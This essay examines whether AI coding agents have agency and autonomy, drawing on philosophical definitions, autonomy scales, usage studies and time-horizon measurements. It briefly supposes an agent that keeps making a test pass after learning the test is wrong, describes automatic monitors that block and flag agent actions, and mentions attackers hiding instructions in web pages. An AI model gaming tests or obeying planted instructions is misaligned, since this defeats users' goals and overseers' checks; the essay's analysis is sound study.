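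Experiments can test whether a system is an agent. In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is usually on the right, and ice on the floor sometimes makes the mouse slip the wrong way. The experimenter moves the cheese to the left in most trials and gives the mouse time to learn. If the mouse starts going left, its choice depended on where the cheese was. If the experimenter instead changes the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way most of the time, a mouse that wants the cheese should start stepping away from the cheese.

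A further experiment separates ends from means. If the experimenter breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, a mouse that cared about its position only as a way to get cheese will stop adjusting to changes in the ice. Similarly, in the invoicing repair, an experimenter could tell the coding agent that the test is wrong, so that passing it no longer means that customers pay the right amount. If the agent still made the test pass, this would be evidence that passing was its goal all along.

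By this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on in the cold. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. So Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat machine learning the same way. A trained policy is usually frozen, so it won't adapt, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

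Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask only whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a decision problem. One can apply this criterion without knowing how the machine was created, but even a machine with no outputs, which cannot affect anything, can meet it.

There are at least three places to draw the boundary of an AI agent. The numbers in the network don't change while people use it, so the network alone is a frozen policy and fails the test. The network together with its training passes, since different rewards would have produced different numbers, but that system includes the company that did the training. The network in its harness during a run probably passes too. If someone swapped a coding agent's tools so that the search command deleted files, the agent would probably stop using the command after one alarming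 result or a sentence of warning in the prompt, without being retrained.

If the system includes the prompt, which grows as the agent works, then the system has adapted, even though only the prompt has changed here and the network's rule for turning prompts into outputs is the same as before. Kenton and colleagues remark that people are easy to test because one can tell them in words that their actions now have different effects. The same is true of an agent that runs on a language model.

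Even if training supplies much of an AI agent's goal-directedness, that would not set it apart from living things. A single bacterium would probably keep swimming towards sugar if sugar became poisonous, though a population of bacteria might evolve to avoid it.

### Reasons, and a history of one's own

Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) sets a higher standard. What someone does is an action if a belief and a desire cause it and together give the person's reason for doing it. In Davidson's example, a man intentionally turns on a light because he wants light and believes that flipping the switch will provide it. He also alerts a burglar, but not intentionally, because he doesn't know the burglar is there. Similarly, if the coding agent did anything intentionally, it was making invoices and refunds agree, and probably not changing some customers' bills by a cent.

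Davidson requires more than Dennett because the belief and the desire must exist and cause the action. He also thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, which excludes bacteria as well as thermostats. The coding agent is a harder case. It wrote that invoices and refunds should agree, that sentence became part of its prompt, and it then made the edit. This looks like a reason causing an action, but it is disputed whether anything in a language model counts as a belief. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) finds it difficult to deny that language models are agents under theories that identify mental states with how a system represents the world and draws inferences, but the paper rejects those theories.

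van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object that if agents must have beliefs and desires, most animals are excluded along with machines. They look for a threshold that a cat can pass without making life or consciousness a condition. Their starting point is that some things are "up to" an agent. It is up to the cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair.

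What is up to an agent depends, in their model, on three things that keep changing as it acts:

- its accessible history, meaning what this individual has learned and achieved
- its adaptive repertoire, the ways it has of interacting with its surroundings
- its environment

An agent must also form new goals while pursuing its original ones. The original goals can come from outside the agent, either from a programmer or from nature. A capuchin monkey, for example, learns from others to get food by cracking things open with a stone, and may then start cracking open anything it finds. A single-celled organism is not an agent, because its reactions seem to depend on its species rather than its experience.

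Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded from systems from 2023 and 2024 that language models were "not agents yet". One of these systems, Coscientist, used GPT-4 to look up chemical reactions and carry one out in a real laboratory. They considered it more of a tool than an agent because people had prepared it for particular tasks. They were more impressed by the simulated inhabitants of a small town, whose memories and plans shaped what they did next. These characters fitted the model of agency inside the simulation, but they sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made up events, and their creators denied that they had genuine agency.

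That verdict only partly carries over to 2026. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested kept their own files, so an individual history is now fairly ordinary for an agent. Forming new goals is the harder condition to meet. Agents routinely form sub-goals, but in that study people still started most of what the agents did.

### Norms of its own

Enactive theories of mind hold that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves going. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, who work in this tradition, set three conditions for agency in *Defining Agency* (2009):

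1. Individuality: the system produces and maintains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings.
2. Normativity: because it has to maintain itself, things can go well or badly for it, which gives it norms of its own.
3. Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its activity and regulates its exchanges with the environment according to those norms.

Barandiaran and Almendros explain how a bacterium meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes its molecules and the membrane around them, which makes sugar good for it and some other compounds poisonous. It swims towards the sugar and absorbs it. By contrast, when a nurse takes care of a hospital patient, what happens serves the patient's norms, but he is not its source, so it isn't his action.

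A language model fails the first condition because people build it, maintain it and supply its power. It fails the second because its standards come from outside. Its developers chose the measure of error used in training, and nothing is at stake for the model if its answer is wrong. It meets the third only in part. A chatbot responds when someone prompts it, but in a harness the model's outputs become part of its later prompts. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this makes the model more of a source of what it does, but they don't think it makes up for failing the other two conditions. They call ChatGPT an automaton that can hold a conversation, a "library-that-talks". Its output is structured by purposes because it learned from text written by people who had purposes.

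They first published this in 2024, but a 2025 revision covers systems up to the middle of that year. Better performance would not change their main conclusion, since a far more capable model would still not maintain itself. Some of their supporting evidence is more dated, such as their observation that a model never detects its own mistakes unless someone prompts it to look. In the invoicing repair, a failing test was enough to make the agent resume work. They could reply that a person wrote the test, so the agent was still correcting itself by someone else's standard.

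The enactive account does explain why, if the repair fails, it is the programmer who has a problem and not the agent. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks that a system can pursue a goal without having anything at stake, because it builds something close to being alive into the definition. An intermediate case would be an agent that has to earn the money for its own computing or else its harness stops calling it. Something would then depend on its success. But it is unclear whether it would have acquired a norm of its own or just another rule from its designer. (Whether a goal that came from someone else can become one's own is a separate question in theories of self-government.)

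### Agency between person and model

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that a language model is an autonomous agent, but they think it can change its user's agency. They call the result "midtended" agency. The word combines "intention", which starts inside a person, with "extended", as in the theory that notebooks and other tools can be parts of someone's mind.

Their main example is a writer whose software continually reads her text and suggests how each sentence might continue, in her own style. Pen and paper also affect what people write, but they don't propose anything. The writer may accept a suggested phrase as exactly what she meant, although she hadn't formed it yet and did not write it. Part of the process of forming her intention has then taken place between her and the model, whereas a secretary who types up a finished letter plays no part in deciding what it says.

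Midtended agency is a stronger idea than amplification, since the tool affects what the person wants to say as well as how much she can do. It also fits fewer cases. It describes a programmer who accepts suggestions line by line, but not the programmer in the invoicing example, at least while she is at lunch. She formed her intention, typed it and left, and the agent settled the rounding rule without her. She might adopt the rule when she reads the changes, but that would be closer to approving a colleague's work.

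### Agency relative to a frame

The table applies six of the definitions to the four cases. Several entries are inferred from a definition because its author does not discuss that case.

| An agent is a system that ... | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess engine | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| senses, acts and affects what it senses later (Franklin and Graesser) | Yes | Yes | Yes, during a game | Yes, during a run |
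| is easier to predict as having beliefs and desires (Dennett) | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| would adapt if its actions had other effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Only with its designers | Probably only with its evolution | Only if someone gives it the new rules or retrains it | The network alone, no; in its harness, often |
| acts because of beliefs and desires (Davidson) | No | No | No | Disputed |
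| has its own history and forms new goals (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil) | No | No | No | Not in 2024 |
| maintains itself and acts on its own norms (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde) | No | Yes | No | No |

The definitions become more demanding down the table, but not along a single scale. The bacterium passes the last one and fails the two above it, while an AI agent might one day do the reverse, so the two can't be ranked by level of agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil look at whether an individual's experience shapes what it does, while the enactivists look at whether anything matters to it.

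In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They argue that whether a system is an agent can only be determined relative to a chosen frame of reference, and that the same is true of whether it meets the conditions Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed. Kenton and colleagues had already found, similarly, that what their own method identifies as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the researcher includes.

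Claims that depend on a reference frame can still be checked once the frame is known. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the ground. Similarly, the agent that always edits the program scores zero for one goal and the maximum for another, without contradiction. If Abel and colleagues are right, frame-dependence also applies to people, so it can't be used to show that machines in particular lack agency.

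Enactivists could reply that a bacterium draws its own boundary by building a membrane, whereas an observer has to decide where an AI agent begins and ends. If so, living things come with a frame that nobody has to choose. Abel and colleagues have to deny this, and it is probably where the two sides disagree most. The reply does not help much with AI agents, though, since both sides accept that somebody has to choose their boundaries.

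How useful a boundary is depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict the next edit should consider the model in its harness, with its files and current prompt. Someone worried about what goals a model has picked up should include its training, as Kenton and colleagues recommend for detecting goal-directed behaviour. Engelbart's frame included the person and her tools, so the coding agent is only one part of it.

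The choice of what to count as the system also affects whether an agent ever starts anything by itself. When a heartbeat timer triggers a run, the prompt comes from outside if the system is only the network. If the system includes the harness and its timer, the run starts from within. If it also includes the owner who switched the timer on, a person started the run.

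## Operational autonomy: how far agents work without a person

Operational autonomy is how much a system does, and for how long, without a person stepping in. It differs from capability, which is how hard a task the system can complete. A nightly backup script that nobody watches has more operational autonomy than a coding agent that could rewrite the shop's entire invoicing program but whose harness makes it ask before every command.

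*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user's involvement. It separates autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency in this sense, but high autonomy if it runs calculations in the background all day. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

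Their "user" can also be another AI agent, so an agent that reports to a second agent at every step has little autonomy by their definition, even if no person has looked at either for a week. By the definition used here, which counts only people, the two together have a lot of autonomy.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy by the user's role. Their example is an agent that researches a report, but the invoicing repair also illustrates the levels.

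| Level and user's role | The invoicing repair at this level | How the programmer can step in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | She runs the test, finds the cause and plans the repair. The agent completes lines of code and explains files when she asks. | She is doing the work, so she can simply ignore a suggestion |
| 2. Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide it. She settles the rounding rule while the agent searches the code and writes tests. | She can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
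| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and makes the repair, but asks her which rounding rule the shop wants. | She can pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not edit its work herself |
| 4. Approver | The agent chooses the rule. It contacts her only if it gets stuck, needs a password or is ready to release the repair. | She can approve or refuse |
| 5. Observer | The agent chooses the rule and releases the repair to the shop. | She can read the log and switch the agent off |

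The lunchtime repair was mostly at level 4, because the agent chose the rule and no change could reach the shop until the programmer had read it. But she could also rewrite the agent's code by hand, which is a level 2 feature. Each level combines who plans, how often the agent consults the user and what the user can change, and a real product can match different levels on each of these.

Scales like this are much older than language models. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The levels range from the person doing the whole job to the computer deciding whether to do it and whether to tell anyone. Halfway up, the computer goes from needing a person's approval to acting unless a person stops it, which is roughly the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop.

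Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. A developer could build any of the five agents in the table from one model with one set of tools. Claude Code supports their argument, since turning off approvals immediately gives the same model more autonomy. It also shows that users help decide the level. A user who approves every request without reading it is effectively an observer, and Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem.

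An "assisted evaluation", a proposed way to measure an agent's level of autonomy, tests how much help the agent needs from a user. The result therefore depends on the agent's capability, and may differ from how much user involvement its developers built in. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also answers questions, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and a coding agent succeeds on 60% of tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% when it can also ask questions. The evaluator would place it at level 3. If its developers then installed a better model that succeeded on 82% of the tasks alone, the agent would move to level 5, even if they hadn't changed how it interacts with its user.

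### How long people let agents run

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured autonomy in everyday use with two sources of data. The first was Claude Code, where the researchers could follow interactive sessions from start to finish. They used all such sessions for some figures and samples of 500,000 for others. The second was a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from the public API, through which other companies build agents on Anthropic's models. These calls come from a wider range of agents, but Anthropic cannot reliably link them into sessions. For privacy reasons, the researchers had Claude classify the material instead of reading it themselves.

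The median turn in Claude Code stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the decline: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

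The rise was smooth, but if better models were the only cause, it should have jumped at each release. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its own staff's use of Claude Code also supports this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

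But turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, so its turns get shorter even though nobody is supervising it more closely. A turn can also be long because something has gone wrong. In 17% of the interruptions, the person stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### Why approvals and interruptions rise together

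Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% among people with about ten sessions to around 9%. These figures seem to conflict if automatic approval signals trust and interruption signals distrust.

The two trends conflict less when one considers how users can stop a bad edit. A programmer who has to approve every action can refuse the edit before it happens, so she rarely needs to interrupt. With approvals off, she can stop the agent during a run only by interrupting it. Anthropic sees the trends together as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving steps to monitoring the work.

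This is plausible, but both figures are averages over users with similar experience, so they don't show that the people who turned off approvals were the ones who interrupted. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, which would need more correction whether or not approvals were on. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study had to start about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the beginning. Even they left about 90% of turns uninterrupted, and the figures don't show whether they were watching during those turns.

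The agent also limits its own autonomy by asking questions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping (35% of cases) was to offer a choice between approaches. The agent repairing the invoices, for example, might have asked which rounding rule to keep. Anthropic trains Claude to ask such questions but cautions that Claude may not ask them at the right moments.

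On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. These are upper estimates of the involvement visible in the records, because Claude was nearly always right when it found no person but sometimes found one who wasn't there. For example, a conversation may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. But someone may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

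The remaining 27% is a share of calls, not the share of agents that work without people. An agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times as much in this sample as one that sends a single email. All the data come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and most come from a field where people can test the results before using them. Trust may grow more slowly in law or medicine.

### Who makes the decisions

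Another way to describe autonomy is to count decisions instead of minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

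The line between planning and execution is not always clear. The rounding rule determines what customers pay, even though it looks like a detail of execution. A classifier that labeled it as execution would count all the planning as the programmer's.

Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. The average was about eight when users made most execution decisions themselves, and 16 when they left most planning and execution decisions to Claude. A typical prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output when Claude rated the user a novice at the task, and 12 actions and 3,200 words when it rated the user an expert.

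So the agent did the most on its own for the users who knew the job best, which counts against the view that autonomy and amplification are opposites. Expert sessions also ended in verified success about twice as often as novice ones. This is better evidence than An's that a user's knowledge matters, although here too Claude judged both the expertise and the success from the same transcripts. The analysis leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and which probably includes most of the agents that run with no person present.

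### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of what agents can do unaided. Its researchers have people complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each one takes. They then give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve to the results. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. In simplified form, the curve is

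p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and b is 1. It would then succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be one hour, so the choice of success rate makes a large difference to the headline figure.

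A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent runs. A model with a four-hour horizon might take ten minutes or a whole day to finish a task that takes a person four hours. Sumner estimated that porting Bun would take a small team a year. Agents did it in eleven days, though he kept stepping in. Conversely, an agent on a heartbeat could run for months without doing anything that would take a person more than a minute.

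People often confuse how long an agent works on its own with how long its tasks would take a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least sixteen hours. METR had estimated that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take people at least that long. Anthropic's February study was more careful. It reported METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 alongside its own 99.9th percentile for working time, about 42 minutes, and warned readers not to compare them directly.

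The time horizon has some bearing on autonomy because nobody answers the model's questions or corrects it partway through METR's tests. It estimates what an agent could do alone if someone let it try. It doesn't measure whether anyone would, since an agent fails as often as it succeeds on tasks at its 50% horizon, and mistakes in the tests have no real consequences.

The newest values are also the least certain. Sixteen hours was already near the top of what METR could measure with its existing tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) warned that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title ends with the words "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish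 a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of these tasks has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. His figures come from a news report by The Information, so they are best treated as approximate.

METR extended its set of tasks to reach such lengths. The human times for the added tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

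Those results fit a wider criticism of the time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut work because software has to be able to mark the answers. He points to internal data from OpenAI and Google in which agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. He also writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Company data are also selective, since employees decide which jobs to give an agent. But a manager deciding whether to leave an agent alone with her company's work would probably learn more from these data than from a benchmark.

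### Agents in AI research

AI companies have begun to report how much of their research is done by agents. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general prompt while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, but none of what Anthropic measured was at AL5.

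The name "leads" is slightly misleading, because someone who leads a project usually helps decide what it is for. The coding agent arguably "led" the invoicing repair, but only after the programmer had told it what to fix. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system would find the problem itself, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. Anthropic produced the ratings from its own Slack messages and other internal records, so the sharp rise is self-reported.

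At this scale, almost all monitoring for dangerous behaviour is automatic. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Software checks every action before it takes effect and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The employees who set the agents to work presumably also look at what the agents produce.

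METR, an outside organisation, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that "fully autonomous contributions" would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised the conclusion, writing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

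METR also estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This does not show that the models worked autonomously, because an assistant can double a team's speed without ever working alone. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees using the newest internal model estimated their own gain at about twelve times, but that METR considered this very weak evidence. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

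Success rates can also hide the help that agents receive. Suppose a company's agents complete 100 research tasks, but a person has to step in during 60 of them. The success rate alone would credit the agents with all 100. Counting the interventions would correct this, but it wouldn't show how much the person contributed. They might have supplied only a password, or they might have supplied the idea that made the work succeed.

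People's time may now limit how much agents do. In an October 2026 report on its own workforce, Anthropic found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. An agent can therefore go a long time without human input because it is waiting for it. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. If those hours include the waiting, the agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per hour of human work. One engineer, quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

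### High autonomy on somebody else's task

Minutes, interventions and time horizons don't measure where a task came from. Anthropic's February study came closer by having Claude rate the autonomy of tool calls from 1 to 10. A low score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant it seemed to be operating independently. Restaurant bookings and small code changes scored 3 to 4. System checks during heartbeats (8.0), cryptocurrency trades (7.7) and meeting reminders (7.6) had some of the highest average scores.

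A meeting reminder is a modest task for an agent. It presumably scored so high because nobody was there at the time, although somebody had almost certainly asked for reminders beforehand. The same goes for many heartbeat checks, where an agent can get a high score for autonomy by waking up and strictly following its owner's checklist.

Suppose two agents run all weekend without anyone intervening. One works through a list its owner wrote on Friday, while the other writes its own list, which the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested almost never did. If the two agents did equally hard tasks equally well, they could get the same results for running time, number of interventions and performance on a test like METR's.

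## The argument that a prompt rules out autonomy

The argument from the prompt has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Everything an AI agent does goes back to a prompt that a person wrote.
2. Whatever goes back in this way to someone else's instruction is not autonomous.
3. So AI agents are not autonomous.

Millière and Buckner make a more limited version of this argument. They ask whether "agent" is the wrong word for systems without goals or motivations of their own, and answer that it largely depends on how demanding a notion of agency one uses. They conclude only that an agent falls short of "pure agential autonomy" because its behaviour stays grounded in a human-written prompt, which leaves open whether it has some lesser kind of autonomy.

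One of their examples, Voyager, is "grounded" only in a broad sense of the word. Voyager was a program that used the language model GPT-4 to explore the video game Minecraft without human help. One part proposed increasingly difficult tasks, another stored the skills the program had acquired, and a third corrected its code when an attempt failed. People designed the procedure that produced the tasks, but nobody chose the individual tasks.

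The science writer Joelle Renstrom gives a popular version of the argument in her WBUR article *Moltbook wants you to believe its AI acts independently. It doesn’t*. Posts on Moltbook can look spontaneous because a periodic heartbeat wakes the agents. But people register the agents and direct them to post about certain subjects, and other agents then join in. Renstrom concludes that "actual autonomy remains both a myth and a marketing ploy". She accepts that the AI generates the posts, including the hymns and sermons of an invented religion called "Crustafarianism". The hymns were therefore written by AI even if a person told an agent to post about religion.

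The argument is valid if "goes back to" means the same thing in both premises. Premise 2 depends on whether a goal that came from someone else can be an agent's own. Premise 1 is a claim about how agents work, so it is easier to test, but it can mean at least three things.

### Started, specified or confined

A prompt may start an agent's run, specify what happens in it, or set limits on it. People tend to mean all three when they call an agent "bounded by its prompt", but a prompt can do any one of them without the others.

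Starting an activity, specifying its result and confining it are different things. An alarm clock gets a person out of bed without specifying what she does that day. A recipe specifies a cake, but it doesn't start anyone baking or stop the baker from adding cinnamon. A fence confines a dog to the garden without making it run or determining where it digs.

Different things can also fill these roles in an AI agent. On a heartbeat run, a timer starts the agent, a checklist specifies what it should do, and the harness's permission rules confine it. A different person may have set up each one. If the checklist file doesn't exist, OpenClaw's wake-up text still starts a run but specifies hardly anything about it.

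Confinement is the easiest of these to overestimate. A sentence in the prompt that forbids a command only makes the model less likely to request it. It is the harness that can make the command impossible, by refusing to carry it out. Nor does a person's prompt keep out other text. Suppose the agent repairing the invoices opens the file with the rounding code and finds a comment: "Do not change before the June audit. Ask Marta first." It stops and reports back without repairing anything. The programmer's request started this run, but a comment she had never seen redirected it. (Attackers use the same mechanism when they hide instructions in web pages that agents will read.)

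A defender of premise 1 could reply that a person wrote the comment too. That is probably true, but that person was writing for colleagues, perhaps years before the shop had an agent. Some of the text that directs a run also has no human author. When the failing test returned "received 3.54", the figure came from a calculation, and it determined what the agent looked for next.

### What a one-line request leaves open

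In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests in real software projects without naming a tool in any prompt. According to Amplifying, which published the study, when a developer tells the agent to "add a database", it installs packages, configures the connections and saves the new code to the project, rather than only suggesting a database.

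Suppose the programmer from the invoicing example types those three words about a small program that keeps customers' complaints in a text file. Her request specifies that the program should end up with a database, and we can reasonably assume she wants it to still work afterwards. Almost everything else is open, which leaves dozens or hundreds of choices. The table lists a few, with a guess at what would settle each.

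| Left open by "add a database" | What would probably settle it |
|---|---|
| Which database product to use | Training, unless the project already uses one |
| Whether to number the complaints or give them long random codes | Training, or the pattern in neighbouring code |
| Whether to install packages without asking | The harness's permission rules |
| Whether to copy the old complaints across | Whether the agent opens the old file |
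| Whether to delete complaints after a year | Perhaps nothing, in which case the program keeps them forever |

Training gives agents habits. Ong and Vikati found that Claude Code often wrote its own solution when it could have used an existing product. It did so in 12 of their 20 tool categories, and custom code was the most common single answer. When asked to add feature flags (switches that turn a feature on for only some users), the agent built its own system instead of recommending LaunchDarkly, a commercial service, though the request allowed either.

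Material an agent finds while working can override these habits. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four coding agents, from two providers and in two harnesses, on six choices between two ways of writing the same thing. When the existing code contained no examples, all four agents preferred the same option in every case. For instance, they identified records by whole numbers and joined the words in field names with underscores. But when six existing pieces of the program all used the other option, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs, without being told to.

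The harness affects which material the agent finds. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Codex combines the instruction files from a project's top folder down to the one it is working in, Mistral Vibe adds a status report from the system that tracks changes to the code, and OpenClaw searches past conversations by default. If that search turned up an old chat in which the programmer complained about a database, the agent might pick a different one without her ever knowing why.

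Researchers call this problem underspecification. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. In the paper's example, the developer of a trip adviser writes a fairly detailed prompt that sets a friendly tone, forbids bookings and requires the model to clear up ambiguous preferences. A user then asks for a week in China in July. The prompt does not specify whether the answer should mention visas or the weather, and models differ on both.

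A longer prompt would settle more, but this has limits. Yang and colleagues found that models followed their instructions less accurately as the number of requirements grew, with a drop of up to 19%. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better. A harder limit to overcome is that people can't write down a requirement they haven't thought of, such as the rounding rule.

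The prompt still matters, because an agent can settle a question that the request left open and get it wrong. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that well-specified prompts beat incomplete ones by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points in mathematics, medical questions and coding. Models were poor at noticing that information was missing and tended to answer anyway, even though only the user could supply it.

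### Varying the model and varying the prompt

One could test how much a prompt specifies by giving several models the same prompt, then giving one model several prompts, and comparing how much the behaviour varies in each case. If the prompt specifies the behaviour, changing the model should make little difference. The table below applies this test to the rounding rule, using invented numbers. Each entry is the number of runs out of 100 in which the agent rounds tax once per invoice rather than once per item.

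| Prompt (all numbers invented) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix the failing test." | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| "The tax test fails. Please repair it." | 94 | 54 | 14 |
| "Fix the failing test. Round tax once per invoice." | 100 | 99 | 98 |

Switching between the first two prompts changes the result by 4 runs in 100, while switching models changes it by 80, so the programmer's sentence has almost no influence on the rule. With Model B, training doesn't determine the rule either, since the same model with the same prompt produces each outcome about half the time. In the last row, the models nearly agree because the prompt now includes the rule, and adding that one sentence takes Model C from 10 runs in 100 to 98.

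The result therefore depends on which prompts one compares. A fair test of premise 1 compares requests that a user would regard as equivalent, because the question is whether the request she made determined the details. Comparing a request to fix the test with a request for a poem could make prompts seem to control everything.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, ran a test of this kind. In December 2025 they asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, repeating each of 10 prompts 100 times. Some prompts only changed the wording, the order of the information or the spelling. Others changed the approach, for example by telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. An automatic system scored each idea for originality.

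The prompt accounted for about 36% of the variation in originality and the model for 41%. Another 12% came from particular combinations of model and prompt, because some models responded much more strongly to certain prompts. The remaining 11% was variation between repeated runs of one model with one prompt. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4% of the variation, the model for 51% and variation between repeated runs for 34%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 produced over 150 ideas per prompt on average, while Gemini 3 Pro produced about 14.

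None of the prompts specified a number of ideas, so their small effect on that number isn't surprising. But most requests also leave details unspecified. The model and chance determined what the prompts left open. When a prompt gave a simple rule, the models followed it. One prompt ruled out colons, and 99.99% of the ideas had none. That prompt also made the ideas more repetitive, which Haase and colleagues had not intended.

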